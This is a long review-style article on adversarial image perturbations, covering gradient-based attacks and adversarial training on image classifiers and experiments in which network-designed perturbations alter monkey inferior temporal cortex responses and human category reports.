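# Image perturbations designed with neural networks that change primate and human visual responses

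## Adversarial images, robust training and the object-recognition pathway of the brain

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimization, that alters a system's response far more than a random change of the same size. The best-known examples are changes to photographs that are too faint for a person to notice but can make an artificial neural network assign the wrong label with high confidence. Since the late 2010s, researchers have applied the same method to primates. They use a network to design a small change to a picture, show the changed picture to a monkey or a person, and measure the firing of neurons or the category the viewer reports. Some of these changes strongly affect neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway, and some change what people report seeing. The experiments bear on whether brains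 and machines share a weakness, and whether engineers who want more reliable machine vision should copy the brain's robustness.

### The panda and the gibbon

GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then changed the pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The network labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although to a human eye both pictures show the same panda.

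Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the effect in deep image networks a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Biggio and colleagues with discovering it independently in 2013, and dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004.

Goodfellow and colleagues traced the effect to simple arithmetic. Suppose that a unit in a network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If every input shifts by ε in the direction that increases the sum, and the weights have average size m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes very little. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the total is about 150,000 times the average contribution of a single value. Random shifts of the same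 size mostly cancel. If the weights are equal in size, random shifts typically change the sum by about √n, or 388, times a single contribution. The calculated change therefore moves the unit nearly four hundred times as far as noise does.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed another account, in which networks use image features that predict the label without causing it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) extend this idea in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, suggesting that people may be far less sensitive to such features. Theorists are still working on the problem, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

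The discovery came just as evidence was growing that these networks could serve as models of the brain. Yamins, Hong and colleagues, in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, had selected a network because it matched human performance at categorizing objects, and found that it also predicted the responses of neurons it had never been fitted to match. In December 2014, the same month as the panda, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, found the networks' internal representation of objects comparable to that of IT. Yet a network that had learned what people learn should not assign different classes to two pictures that look identical to people. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural pictures but not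 on others. They also noted that one adversarial picture often misleads several networks with different designs and different training pictures, suggesting that the networks shared a flaw that people lacked.

The comparison was uneven, though. Researchers had found the perturbations by searching through a network's own workings, but they had only shown people the results, and nobody had run the search on a person.

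### How the search works

Write x for the picture, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to a stated label. An untargeted attack looks for any wrong answer:

choose δ to make L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A targeted attack looks for one particular wrong answer, t:

choose δ to make L(x + δ, t) as small as possible, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

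The bars stand for some measure of size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker allows. The problem would be trivial without a budget, because the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

Both searches rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For every pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that value rose slightly. The panda attack took a single step: it computed the gradient once and moved each value by ε in the direction that raised the loss. The standard method today, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

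xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ).

The search begins at a random point within the budget around the original picture. Each step computes the gradient ∇L at the current picture, keeps only its sign for each pixel value, and moves every value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then replaces the result with the nearest picture within the budget. For example, a pixel might start at 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 per pixel and steps of 2. If the random start puts it at 103, three upward steps would carry it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection would return the last value to 108. If the budget limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until it fits. A targeted attack replaces y with t and moves the values in the opposite direction to lower L.

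Such a search could get stuck at a poor solution, because the loss has many peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks lay far apart, but their heights were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. Their experiments could not rule out a rare, much higher peak that gradients fail to reach, so the attack finds a bad case but does not prove that it is the worst.

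### Training against the search

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower the average loss on a set of labelled pictures. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within the budget:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of pictures, the computer perturbs every picture by running projected gradient descent against the current network, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed pictures. It then repeats the process on the next batch, using the updated network.

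The quality of the inner search matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on one-step perturbations of handwritten digits, which cut the network's error rate on such perturbations from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way adapt to the narrow set of changes that a single step produces and have no robustness against the multi-step search. Training on the multi-step search worked better but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' large network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8 per pixel. Those figures date from 2017, but NIST still lists resistance to such attacks without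 loss of accuracy as an open problem, and notes that generating attacks throughout training takes extra computation.

A *standard network* is trained only on ordinary images, while a *robust network* is also trained on adversarially perturbed ones. A large enough perturbation still changes a robust network's output, and a designer can use the network's gradients to find such perturbations, as with a standard network. A *guide model* is a network used in this way to design perturbations for another system.

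### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between, such as knowing a network's design but not its weights. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) uses "gray-box" for a test in which the target has the same design and training recipe as the guide model but began training from different random weights.

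Attacks without full knowledge of the target often succeed through transfer, because a perturbation designed on one system frequently works on another trained for the same task. An attacker can query the target, train a substitute model on its answers, run a white-box search on the substitute, and submit the result to the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports misclassification rates of 96.19% on a commercial Amazon system and 88.94% on a Google one, using 800 queries for each. Experiments on brains use much the same method, with recorded neurons or human viewers as the target.

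### From the eye to inferior temporal cortex

Object recognition in primates depends on the ventral stream, a chain of areas along the underside of the brain. Signals from the eye reach the cortex at area V1 and pass through V2 and V4 to IT. V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles in small patches of the visual field, V4 neurons to the curvature of boundaries, and IT neurons to more complex shapes, according to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*. *Enhanced HMAX model with feedforward feature learning for multiclass categorization* states that the patch a neuron covers grows about 2.5-fold from one stage to the next.

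This chain has to recognize an object even though the object casts a different image on the eye whenever its position, size, angle or lighting changes. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, describe the solution geometrically. They treat the firing rates of all the neurons in an area as the coordinates of a point. In the early areas, the points produced by different views of a car are tangled among the points produced by other objects. By IT, they have separated enough that a weighted sum of the firing rates, compared with a threshold, can distinguish cars from everything else. The final layer of an image classifier similarly uses weighted sums of the activity in the second-to-last layer, so researchers often treat IT as a rough counterpart of the second-to-last layer.

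All this happens in under 200 milliseconds. There is also causal evidence for the role of IT. Damage to it can impair the ability to tell complex objects apart, though the deficits vary and some studies found none. Artificially activating IT neurons in monkeys biases what the animals report seeing. The likely human counterpart of IT is the lateral occipital cortex and its surroundings, though DiCarlo and colleagues caution that the match is not well established.

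### Recording neurons and predicting them

Experimenters record from IT directly with multi-electrode arrays, small grids of needle-like electrodes implanted in the cortex that pick up the electrical spikes of nearby cells. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, used two such arrays, each with 99 channels, in a monkey trained to hold its gaze still. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of grey. For each electrode, they counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared, to allow for the time signals take to reach IT. An electrode usually picks up several neurons at once, so each count belongs to a neural site rather than a single cell. Counts also vary between showings of the same picture, so experimenters repeat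 each picture to average out some of that noise.

An encoding model is a formula, fitted to these recordings, that predicts a site's response to any picture. Experimenters usually start with a network already trained to classify photographs. They run the pictures shown during recording through it, take the activity of an intermediate layer, and fit a weighted sum of that activity to the spike counts at each site. Guo and colleagues gave each site one set of weights for the kinds of feature in the layer and another for their positions in the picture. They started with a robust version of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. They had compared candidates on similarity to IT, on prediction of IT responses to pictures held back from the fitting, and on how well perturbations designed on each candidate transferred to real neurons. The same network and layer did best on all three tests. Guo and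 colleagues then adjusted the entire network, along with the fitted weights, to the responses they recorded.

An encoding model is a network, so an experimenter can use its gradients to design images for neurons. In 2019, three teams (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo; Ponce and colleagues; and Walker and colleagues) used networks to synthesize whole images that drive visual neurons. Guo and colleagues describe these methods as having effectively no limit on how much they could change the image. The synthesized images show what a neuron responds to when everything in the picture is free to change. Researchers can also make a small perturbation to a given photograph to test whether the response is stable among pictures that look almost the same.

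### Attacking a brain through a model of it

No one can run a white-box attack on a brain, because that would require the gradient of a real neuron's response with respect to every pixel, and hence a complete working description of the circuits between the eye and the neuron. Trying random changes is no substitute, because a picture has so many pixels that random changes almost never point in the most effective direction. Experimenters must instead search for perturbations on a model and hope that they transfer to the brain. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the same method for attacking a classifier whose gradients are hidden. The attacker trains a smooth model to imitate the classifier, finds adversarial images for the imitation, and uses them on the original.

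It follows that any sensitivity found in a brain is a lower bound. Let r(x) be a site's true response to picture x, and let S be the largest change in r that any perturbation within the budget could produce. The search on the model yields one particular perturbation, δ′. Since δ′ is only one of the perturbations over which S is the maximum,

|r(x + δ′) − r(x)| ≤ S.

A better model may bring the left side closer to S, but no model can raise it above S. Measurement noise can still do so, because two noisy counts differ even when the underlying response has not changed. Guo and colleagues guarded against this by counting a change as positive only when it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise, so wrong predictions lowered their estimate.

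A perturbation that strongly changes a neuron's response shows that the neuron is at least that sensitive, but if the response doesn't change, either the neuron is stable or the model may have predicted the wrong direction. Comparing a network under a white-box attack with a brain under a transferred attack is therefore biased towards finding the brain more robust. For human judgements, Gaziv and colleagues reduced this bias by comparing people with a second network that had also played no part in designing the perturbations.

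## How small a perturbation is, and when it changes what the picture shows

Comparing a brain with a network also requires a common measure of perturbation size. Researchers use several measures, and one grows with the number of pixels, so a size limit, or budget, of 10 in one paper can mean a fainter change than a budget of 8 in another. The budget also doesn't determine whether people notice the change or whether the picture still shows the same thing.

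### Measures of size

Image files store the N = 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, a red, a green and a blue one for each pixel, as intensity levels from 0 to 255. Many papers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. If a perturbation changes the values by δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_N, the usual measures of its size are:

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²)

L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

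Mean squared error: MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²) / N

The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between two pictures treated as points with N coordinates. The largest possible distance, between an all-black and an all-white picture, is √150,528, or about 388, because each of the 150,528 values changes by 1. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change in any single value.

The square root of the MSE is the root-mean-square (RMS) change, roughly the typical change per value. It follows from the definitions that

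‖δ‖₂ = √N × RMS change.

This formula converts an MSE into an L2 norm exactly. An L-infinity budget gives only an upper bound, because the L2 norm reaches ε × √N only if every value changes by the full ε. For example, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, let each value change by up to 32 levels, so the L2 norm is at most 32/255 × 388, or about 48.7.

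*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) used MSEs of 200 to 800 on the scale from 0 to 255. These correspond to RMS changes of 14.1 to 28.3 levels and L2 norms of about 21 to 43. The paper's conversion formula gives L2 norms of 12.4 to 24.8 because it counts one brightness value per pixel instead of three colour values. The RMS change is the same with both counts.

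A drawback of the L2 norm is that it grows with the number of values, even when each value changes by the same amount. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 pictures by changing each value by at most 8 levels. Those pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so the L2 norm cannot exceed 1.7. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same limit allows an L2 norm of up to 12.2.

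The norms also allow different kinds of change. Under an L-infinity budget of 4 levels, no value can change by more than 4, so a large total change has to be spread across many values. The L2 norm of such a change is at most 6.1, but an L2 budget of 6.1 would also let an attacker turn twelve pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged.

### The experiments on one scale

The usual budget for robust classifiers of ordinary photographs is four levels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) selected four classifiers, the best of which correctly classifies 79.7% of unaltered pictures and 62.3% under attack at that budget. Most experiments on people have used larger changes. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues,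 2025), a recent experiment on monkeys, set no pixel budget and instead limited the predicted side effects on other neural sites.

| Study | Tested on | Budget as stated | L2 norm, values from 0 to 1 | RMS change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Networks, people | L-infinity, 8 levels | ≤ 1.7 | ≤ 8 |
| Reznik and colleagues | Networks | L-infinity, 4 levels | ≤ 6.1 | ≤ 4 |
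| Guo and colleagues | Monkeys | L2, 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 0.7 to 6.6 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, untimed viewing | People | L-infinity, 2 to 16 levels | ≤ 3.5 to ≤ 27.8 | ≤ 2 to ≤ 16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Monkeys, people | MSE, 200 to 800 | 21 to 43 | 14 to 28 |
| Elsayed and colleagues | People | L-infinity, 32 levels | ≤ 48.7 | ≤ 32 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023 | People | L2, 0.1 to 50 | 0.1 to 50 | 0.07 to 33 |
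| Gaziv and colleagues, 2025 | Monkeys | None on pixels | Not stated | Not stated |

The L2 figures assume pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, except those for Bartoldson and colleagues (32 by 32) and Veerabadran and colleagues (256 by 256).

Turning one pixel from black to white changes its three color values by 1 and gives an L2 norm of √3, or 1.73, which is more than the smallest perturbation in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that two photographs typically differ by an L2 norm of about 130, an RMS change of 85 levels. The human and monkey faces that Yuan and colleagues used differed by a similar amount, with a typical MSE of 6,500, or an RMS change of 81 levels.

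Gaziv and colleagues also estimated that people still recognize objects after random changes with an L2 norm of up to 30. They therefore assumed that most researchers would expect human judgement to be stable for perturbations of up to this size.

### What people notice

When researchers call a perturbation small, they may mean any of four things. People may be unable to tell the changed picture from the original. They may notice the change but ignore it and still name the object correctly. The perturbation may mislead them into a wrong answer even though the picture's content has not changed. Or it may change the content, so that a new answer is correct.

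Guo and colleagues tested whether people could detect the perturbations. Fifty people saw two pictures for 100 milliseconds each, separated by 100 milliseconds of grey, and reported whether they were completely identical. Half the trials paired a perturbed picture with its original and half repeated the same picture, so guessing would score 50%. With perturbations of ε = 1, designed for monkey IT sites that did respond to them, people scored 51%. They scored 97.4% on check trials with two different photographs, showing that they were paying attention. The result covers only brief views and the smallest budget in an experiment that went up to ε = 10. People who can switch back and forth between the two pictures might do better.

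Claims about how visible larger perturbations are often rely on the researchers' own judgment. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues looked at theirs and described them as nearly imperceptible. Yuan and colleagues set their lower limit at an MSE of 200 because they considered it barely perceptible, but Guo and colleagues described the whole range from 200 to 800 as clearly visible. Visibility also depends on the pattern, since the same RMS change may be easy to see in a blue sky and hard to see in grass.

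People can notice a perturbation and still classify the picture correctly. Elsayed and colleagues chose 32 levels so that the change would be noticeable on the screen but a person with unlimited time would still name the original class. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors classifying single pictures even when values changed by up to 16 levels. Yet in other, harder tasks, changes of only 2 levels slightly biased people's choices.

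### When the picture itself changes

The distance between two pictures doesn't reliably indicate whether they show the same thing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19, and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry, a change with a norm of 22. When they instead added random noise with the same L2 norms to the original photographs, the goldfinch and the crab remained plainly visible. Guo and colleagues concluded that with an L2 budget above about 20, anyone can change what people report seeing by pasting in another object, without a model of the brain.

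A rough calculation shows why such a small budget is enough. If replacing a whole photograph takes a perturbation of about 130, replacing a fraction p of its area takes about 130 × √p. A budget of 20 then covers 2.4% of the picture, a square of about 34 by 34 pixels, and a budget of 30 covers 5.3%, or about 52 by 52. The limit at 20 is not sharp, because a smaller object, or one with colours close to those it replaces, takes a smaller perturbation.

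The argument applies fully to an L2 budget, such as the one Gaziv and colleagues used in their 2023 experiment. It is weaker against Elsayed and colleagues, even though their perturbations convert to an L2 norm of as much as 48.7. Their L-infinity budget kept any value from changing by more than an eighth of the full range, which rules out an ordinary pasted object. Still, Tramèr and colleagues cite a case where changing each value by only 16 levels gave a cat the look of a shower-curtain print. Yuan and colleagues set their upper MSE limit at 800, well below the average of 2,800 between a human face and the nearest of 250 monkey faces. A small L2 norm therefore does not prove that the content stayed the same, though none of this shows that any particular perturbation did paste something in.

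A network can therefore fail in two opposite ways. In what Tramèr and colleagues call a sensitivity adversarial example, the network's answer changes although the correct label does not. In an invariance adversarial example, the correct label changes but the network's answer stays the same. The researchers assume that a "labeling oracle", in practice a group of people, decides which label is correct.

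Tramèr and colleagues tested the second kind of failure on handwritten digits. One of them edited 50 digits by hand, changing no pixel value by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The team then tested a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the standard test digits, no change within the same limit could alter its correct answer. This network agreed with the human judges on only 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even when the edited picture showed a different digit.

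A limit of 0.4 is 102 levels, far more than anyone allows for photographs. But content may also change within ordinary limits. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their most robust network with changes of at most 8 levels, and estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked pictures. The study was small, and the pictures have so few pixels that altering a few can matter a good deal. Bartoldson and colleagues call such pictures "invalid" because the original label no longer fits, which implies that people answered correctly, but they also describe them as evidence that human vision is brittle, which implies that people were fooled.

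A better measure of distance would not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always places pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure, a computer could label any new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

### What it means to fool a person

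For a network f and a standard of correctness O, a perturbation fools the network if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while O(x + δ) = O(x) = f(x).

Human judgement usually serves as O when the target is a network. But if the target is a person, f is also a human judgement, and if f and O are the same judgement, the conditions contradict each other and nobody can be fooled. Elsayed and colleagues recognized this and stressed that an adversarial image causes a *mistake*, not merely a departure from what people say. They counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the human label of the unaltered picture, assuming that their perturbations were too small to change the true class. They supported this assumption by appealing to the judgement of viewers with unlimited time, but offered little data on such viewers beyond example pictures and an email survey of 13 participants.

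So they relied on two standards, the original picture's label and the judgement of a viewer who has time to look. Three familiar kinds of picture show where each standard fails.

The duck-rabbit is a drawing that people can see as either animal. A slight change to the outline might lead more people to say "rabbit", but this would bias their answers without causing a mistake, because the original had no single correct label and an unhurried viewer sees both animals. The same is largely true when Veerabadran and colleagues ask which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat.

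In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, no matter how long people look at them. So viewers can take their time and agree with each other but still be wrong, which they can check with a ruler. But no instrument measures whether a picture shows a cat. The nearest equivalent is a record of what was in front of the camera, and a perturbed photograph may no longer correspond to any real scene.

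Suppose an artist repaints the dog in a photograph as a cat. The camera recorded a dog and the original label is "dog", but people who answer "cat" are right. An experimenter who used the original label as the standard would count them as fooled. A viewer with plenty of time would answer correctly here, but would still misjudge the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines.

Neither standard works in all three cases, so anyone who claims that people were fooled should name the standard they used. An image is then adversarial for humans if it meets two conditions. Its perturbation, within a stated budget, must change people's category reports more than control changes of the same size do, and a named standard other than those reports must show that the content is unchanged. For images shown briefly, the standard can be what people see when they look longer. This fails for some perturbations designed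 with robust networks because, as Bartoldson and colleagues note, people may not find the original category even with extra time. In the 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, about 90% of reports no longer named the original category at a budget of 30. This figure doesn't show whether people misjudged the pictures or correctly described what the altered pictures showed.

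## Changing the firing of single sites in monkey inferior temporal cortex

Spike counts show whether a neural site responds differently to a perturbed picture, without anyone having to decide what the picture really shows. In 2022, Guo and colleagues measured how much a very small perturbation can change the firing of a site in IT, and compared the result with units inside artificial networks. The measurement shows that IT sites are far more sensitive than most researchers had assumed. The comparison with artificial networks, which gave the paper its title, depends on several further assumptions.

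### Sensitivity relative to a site's usual range

Let r(x) be a site's average response to picture x. Its adversarial sensitivity at a budget ε is the largest change that any perturbation within the budget can produce, averaged over pictures and divided by σ, the spread of the site's responses to unaltered pictures:

S(ε) = average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x + δ) − r(x)| ] / σ.

Dividing by σ allows a comparison between a brain and a network. A neural site's response is measured in spikes per second and a network unit's activity is on an arbitrary scale, so their raw changes can't be compared directly. If a site's responses to ordinary photographs have a spread of 40 spikes per second, and the worst perturbation changes its response by 20, its sensitivity is 0.5. A network unit whose activity has a spread of 0.4 and changes by 0.2 has the same sensitivity.

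An experimenter can search directly for the maximum change in a network unit's response, but has to estimate it for a neural site using perturbations designed on a model. Changes in the wrong direction count as negative, so noise in the spike counts averages out, because it is as likely to push the measured change in the predicted direction as in the opposite one. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

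### Six days of attacks

The experiment ran for six days on one monkey. The model was a robust ResNet-50 with a fitted readout for each recorded site. Gaziv and colleagues later followed the same approach, using a version of this network with a training budget of 2.0.

Guo and colleagues fitted the model to the site's responses, ran projected gradient descent on the model to design perturbed pictures, and showed these to the monkey. They then added the new responses to the training data, retrained the model, and designed new perturbations for the next session.

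The retraining addresses a weakness of any attack that uses a model. The search looks for pictures that change the model's output most, and the model's predictions for some of those pictures are wrong. A model fitted only to ordinary photographs has not been trained on faint, structured changes, so its errors on them can be large. Recording the site's real responses to the attack pictures provides the data needed to correct these errors. The next search then has fewer errors to exploit and must find changes that also affect the neurons.

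At ε = 1, the perturbations designed for the sixth day changed the sites' responses 2.7 times as much as those designed for the second day. The perturbation budget stayed the same throughout, and people who saw the images briefly could not detect changes of that size.

Two controls show that the direction of the change matters, not only its size. Gaussian noise of the same norm had a much weaker effect, and so did interpolation, which moves a picture a short distance in a straight line towards another photograph. Two photographs typically differ by an L2 norm of about 130, so a step of 1 mixes in less than 1% of the second. Interpolation is the more informative control because it moves the picture towards something that visual neurons ordinarily respond to, whereas a site might not respond to noise because noise doesn't look like anything in particular.

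### Firing above the preferred category

A perturbation can change a site's firing by a large amount relative to the spread of its responses without changing which categories the site prefers. For example, a site that responds strongly to faces and weakly to chairs might respond a little more to a perturbed chair, but still less than to a face. Guo and colleagues therefore tested, at 17 sites, whether perturbed pictures from non-preferred categories could produce stronger responses than unaltered pictures from preferred ones.

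The reversal came at a budget between about 2.5 and 4. At ε = 10, the perturbed pictures produced about 310 spikes per second on average, 44% more than the 216 for the most preferred categories. These rates sum the spikes of several neurons at each site.

At the crossover, the perturbation was probably too small to draw even a small picture of the preferred object. On the same rough calculation as for pasted objects, a norm of 4 is enough to replace a patch of about 7 by 7 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, and even a norm of 10 covers only about 17 by 17. A faint pattern spread across the whole picture could still carry some features of the preferred category, and these may be enough to drive a neuron that responds to features rather than to whole objects. So the result shows that the site's firing no longer indicates which category the picture belongs to. Spike counts from 17 sites can't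 show whether the monkey would also have misjudged the picture.

### The comparison with network units

Guo and colleagues then compared the sensitivity of 21 IT sites with that of units in the penultimate layer of several networks. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of robust networks.

The tenfold gap fits the common belief that primate vision is much more stable than ordinary machine vision. *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (2020), an early version of the study by Yuan and colleagues, emphasized that fooling primate vision took an image change over 100 times larger than fooling an ensemble of networks did. If that factor refers to mean squared error, the measure Yuan and colleagues generally use, it equals a factor of about ten in the L2 norm, similar to the gap here. The agreement may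 be a coincidence, since one figure is for single sites and the other is for whole systems.

The comparison with robust networks was surprising. Many researchers had hoped to make networks more robust by making them more like IT, but units made robust by adversarial training alone changed their responses no more than IT sites did. The paper has two titles, which differ in how strongly they state this result. The stronger one, *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*, is in the listing of the machine-learning conference ICML. In the conference's published proceedings, Guo and colleagues instead write "may already be" and "corresponding biological neural representations". Both changes are justified, because whether results from 21 sites support a claim about representations depends on how the sites and the units were chosen and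 measured.

### From 21 sites to a claim about representations

All 21 sites came from one monkey, so they cannot show how much sensitivity varies between animals. The tenfold gap is large enough to remain despite considerable variation between monkeys. But IT sites were only slightly more sensitive than robust units, and another monkey could easily reverse that difference. A modest reversal would not refute the title, which requires only that the two be about equally sensitive.

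The pooling of neurons at each electrode is harder to dismiss, since it could shift the result in either direction. Suppose that an electrode picks up k neurons with equal spreads and equal sensitivities, and that their responses change in proportion to the perturbation. Let ρ be the average correlation between their responses to ordinary pictures, and let c be the average cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is 1 if the same perturbation is best for all of them and 0 if their best perturbations have nothing in common. The sensitivity of the pooled site, divided by that of one neuron, is then

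√( [1 + (k − 1)c] / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ).

With five neurons, ρ = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the ratio is 0.8, so the site looks a fifth less sensitive than its neurons. At the opposite extreme, the five neurons have unrelated preferences (ρ = 0) but one perturbation moves them all (c = 1). The ratio is then √5, so the site looks more than twice as sensitive as any of its neurons. This extreme is implausible because neighbouring neurons in IT often have related preferences, but no one has measured c. Network units involve no such pooling, so an error of this size could make sites and robust units look clearly different when their sensitivity is roughly equal, though it could not produce a tenfold gap.

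Guo and colleagues had picked layer 4.0 of the robust ResNet-50 as the best model of IT, but they took the units for the comparison from the penultimate layer. Layer 4.0 is the first of three blocks in the network's last stage. The penultimate layer comes after the other two and averages each feature over every position in the picture. Sensitivity can grow or shrink through those steps, and averaging over positions may hide changes that affect only part of the picture. The penultimate layer is a natural choice for comparing the last stage before each system's decision. But the word "corresponding" in the title implies a comparison of the most similar representations, and layer 4.0 is the natural choice for that.

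Even within the right layer, many units may have no counterpart in IT. *Reverse Predictivity* reverses the usual test and measures how well the activity of macaque IT predicts the units of a network. In networks that explained about half the variance in IT responses, IT activity could not predict many of the units at all. Predictions from one monkey to another worked equally well in both directions, which suggests that the mismatch reflects a real difference between networks and brains, not a by-product of the method. An average over all units in a layer therefore mixes units that resemble IT neurons with units that don't, and the two kinds may differ in sensitivity. A closer comparison would use only the units that IT activity can predict.

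Robust training also does not guarantee a better overall match. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* measures how far two systems agree, picture by picture, in the evidence they provide for one category over another. Nine adversarially trained networks had an average correlation of 0.27 with macaque V4 and IT, slightly lower than other networks. Networks trained in similar ways agreed strongly with each other, at 0.69. The units of robust networks may still have the right sensitivity, but these results mean that equal sensitivity is not evidence that robust networks and IT respond to the same things.

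The normalization makes measured sensitivity depend on the choice of photographs. A varied set produces a wide spread of responses, so the same absolute change counts for less than it would with a narrow set. The set has to be the same for brains and networks, and even then it may suit one better than the other. A unit that is silent for nearly every photograph has a small σ, so a modest change will look very large. Any noise that remains in the averaged spike counts widens a site's measured spread and so lowers its apparent sensitivity, while a network unit is unaffected because it gives exactly the same output every time.

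### Single units and the whole readout

The largest step in the argument is from single units to representations. A category judgement, in a network and probably in the brain, depends on a weighted sum of many units. We can know how much each unit's response can be changed on its own without knowing how much one perturbation can change the sum.

In a hypothetical example, 100 units have equal weights, and all responses are measured in multiples of σ. Each unit's average response differs by 0.5 between dogs and cats, so the sum differs by 50, and a perturbation has to shift it by about 25 to move a typical dog to the midpoint. The worst perturbation within the budget can move any single unit by 1. If all the units share the same worst perturbation, it moves the sum by 100, four times as far as needed. If their worst perturbations are at right angles to one another, the best compromise moves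 the sum by only √100, or 10, which is less than the 25 needed.

Two systems can therefore have identical unit sensitivities and differ tenfold in the stability of their outputs. Guo and colleagues attacked sites one at a time, so their data do not show how stable the overall output of IT is. This is easier to measure in the networks, where one can attack the final output directly. Robust networks do well on that test because adversarial training lowers the loss at the output and changes the units only to achieve this.

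The measure also covers only robustness to faint perturbations. Fog, a new camera angle or a change in lighting can alter a photograph by far more than an L2 norm of 10, and primates cope well with these changes. A network that matches IT on faint perturbations might still be less robust than IT to all of these larger changes. The experiment supports a narrower claim than either title: in one monkey, the average IT site could be pushed at least about as far from its usual response, relative to the spread of its responses, as the average unit in the penultimate layer of a robust ResNet-50.

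### Why the brain's figure is probably too low

The original title can be defended well against some of these doubts. The figures for IT are lower bounds on its sensitivity, while those for networks come from white-box attacks. The comparison was therefore biased in the brain's favour, and the brain still did not appear more robust than the networks.

The 2.7-fold gain shows that the bias is substantial. If the experiment had stopped on the second day, the sites would have seemed well under half as sensitive as they did on the sixth, and IT would have looked clearly more robust than any of the networks. That ranking reversed because the model became better at attacking the neurons, which did not themselves have to change. There is no reason to think that the model had stopped improving by the sixth day.

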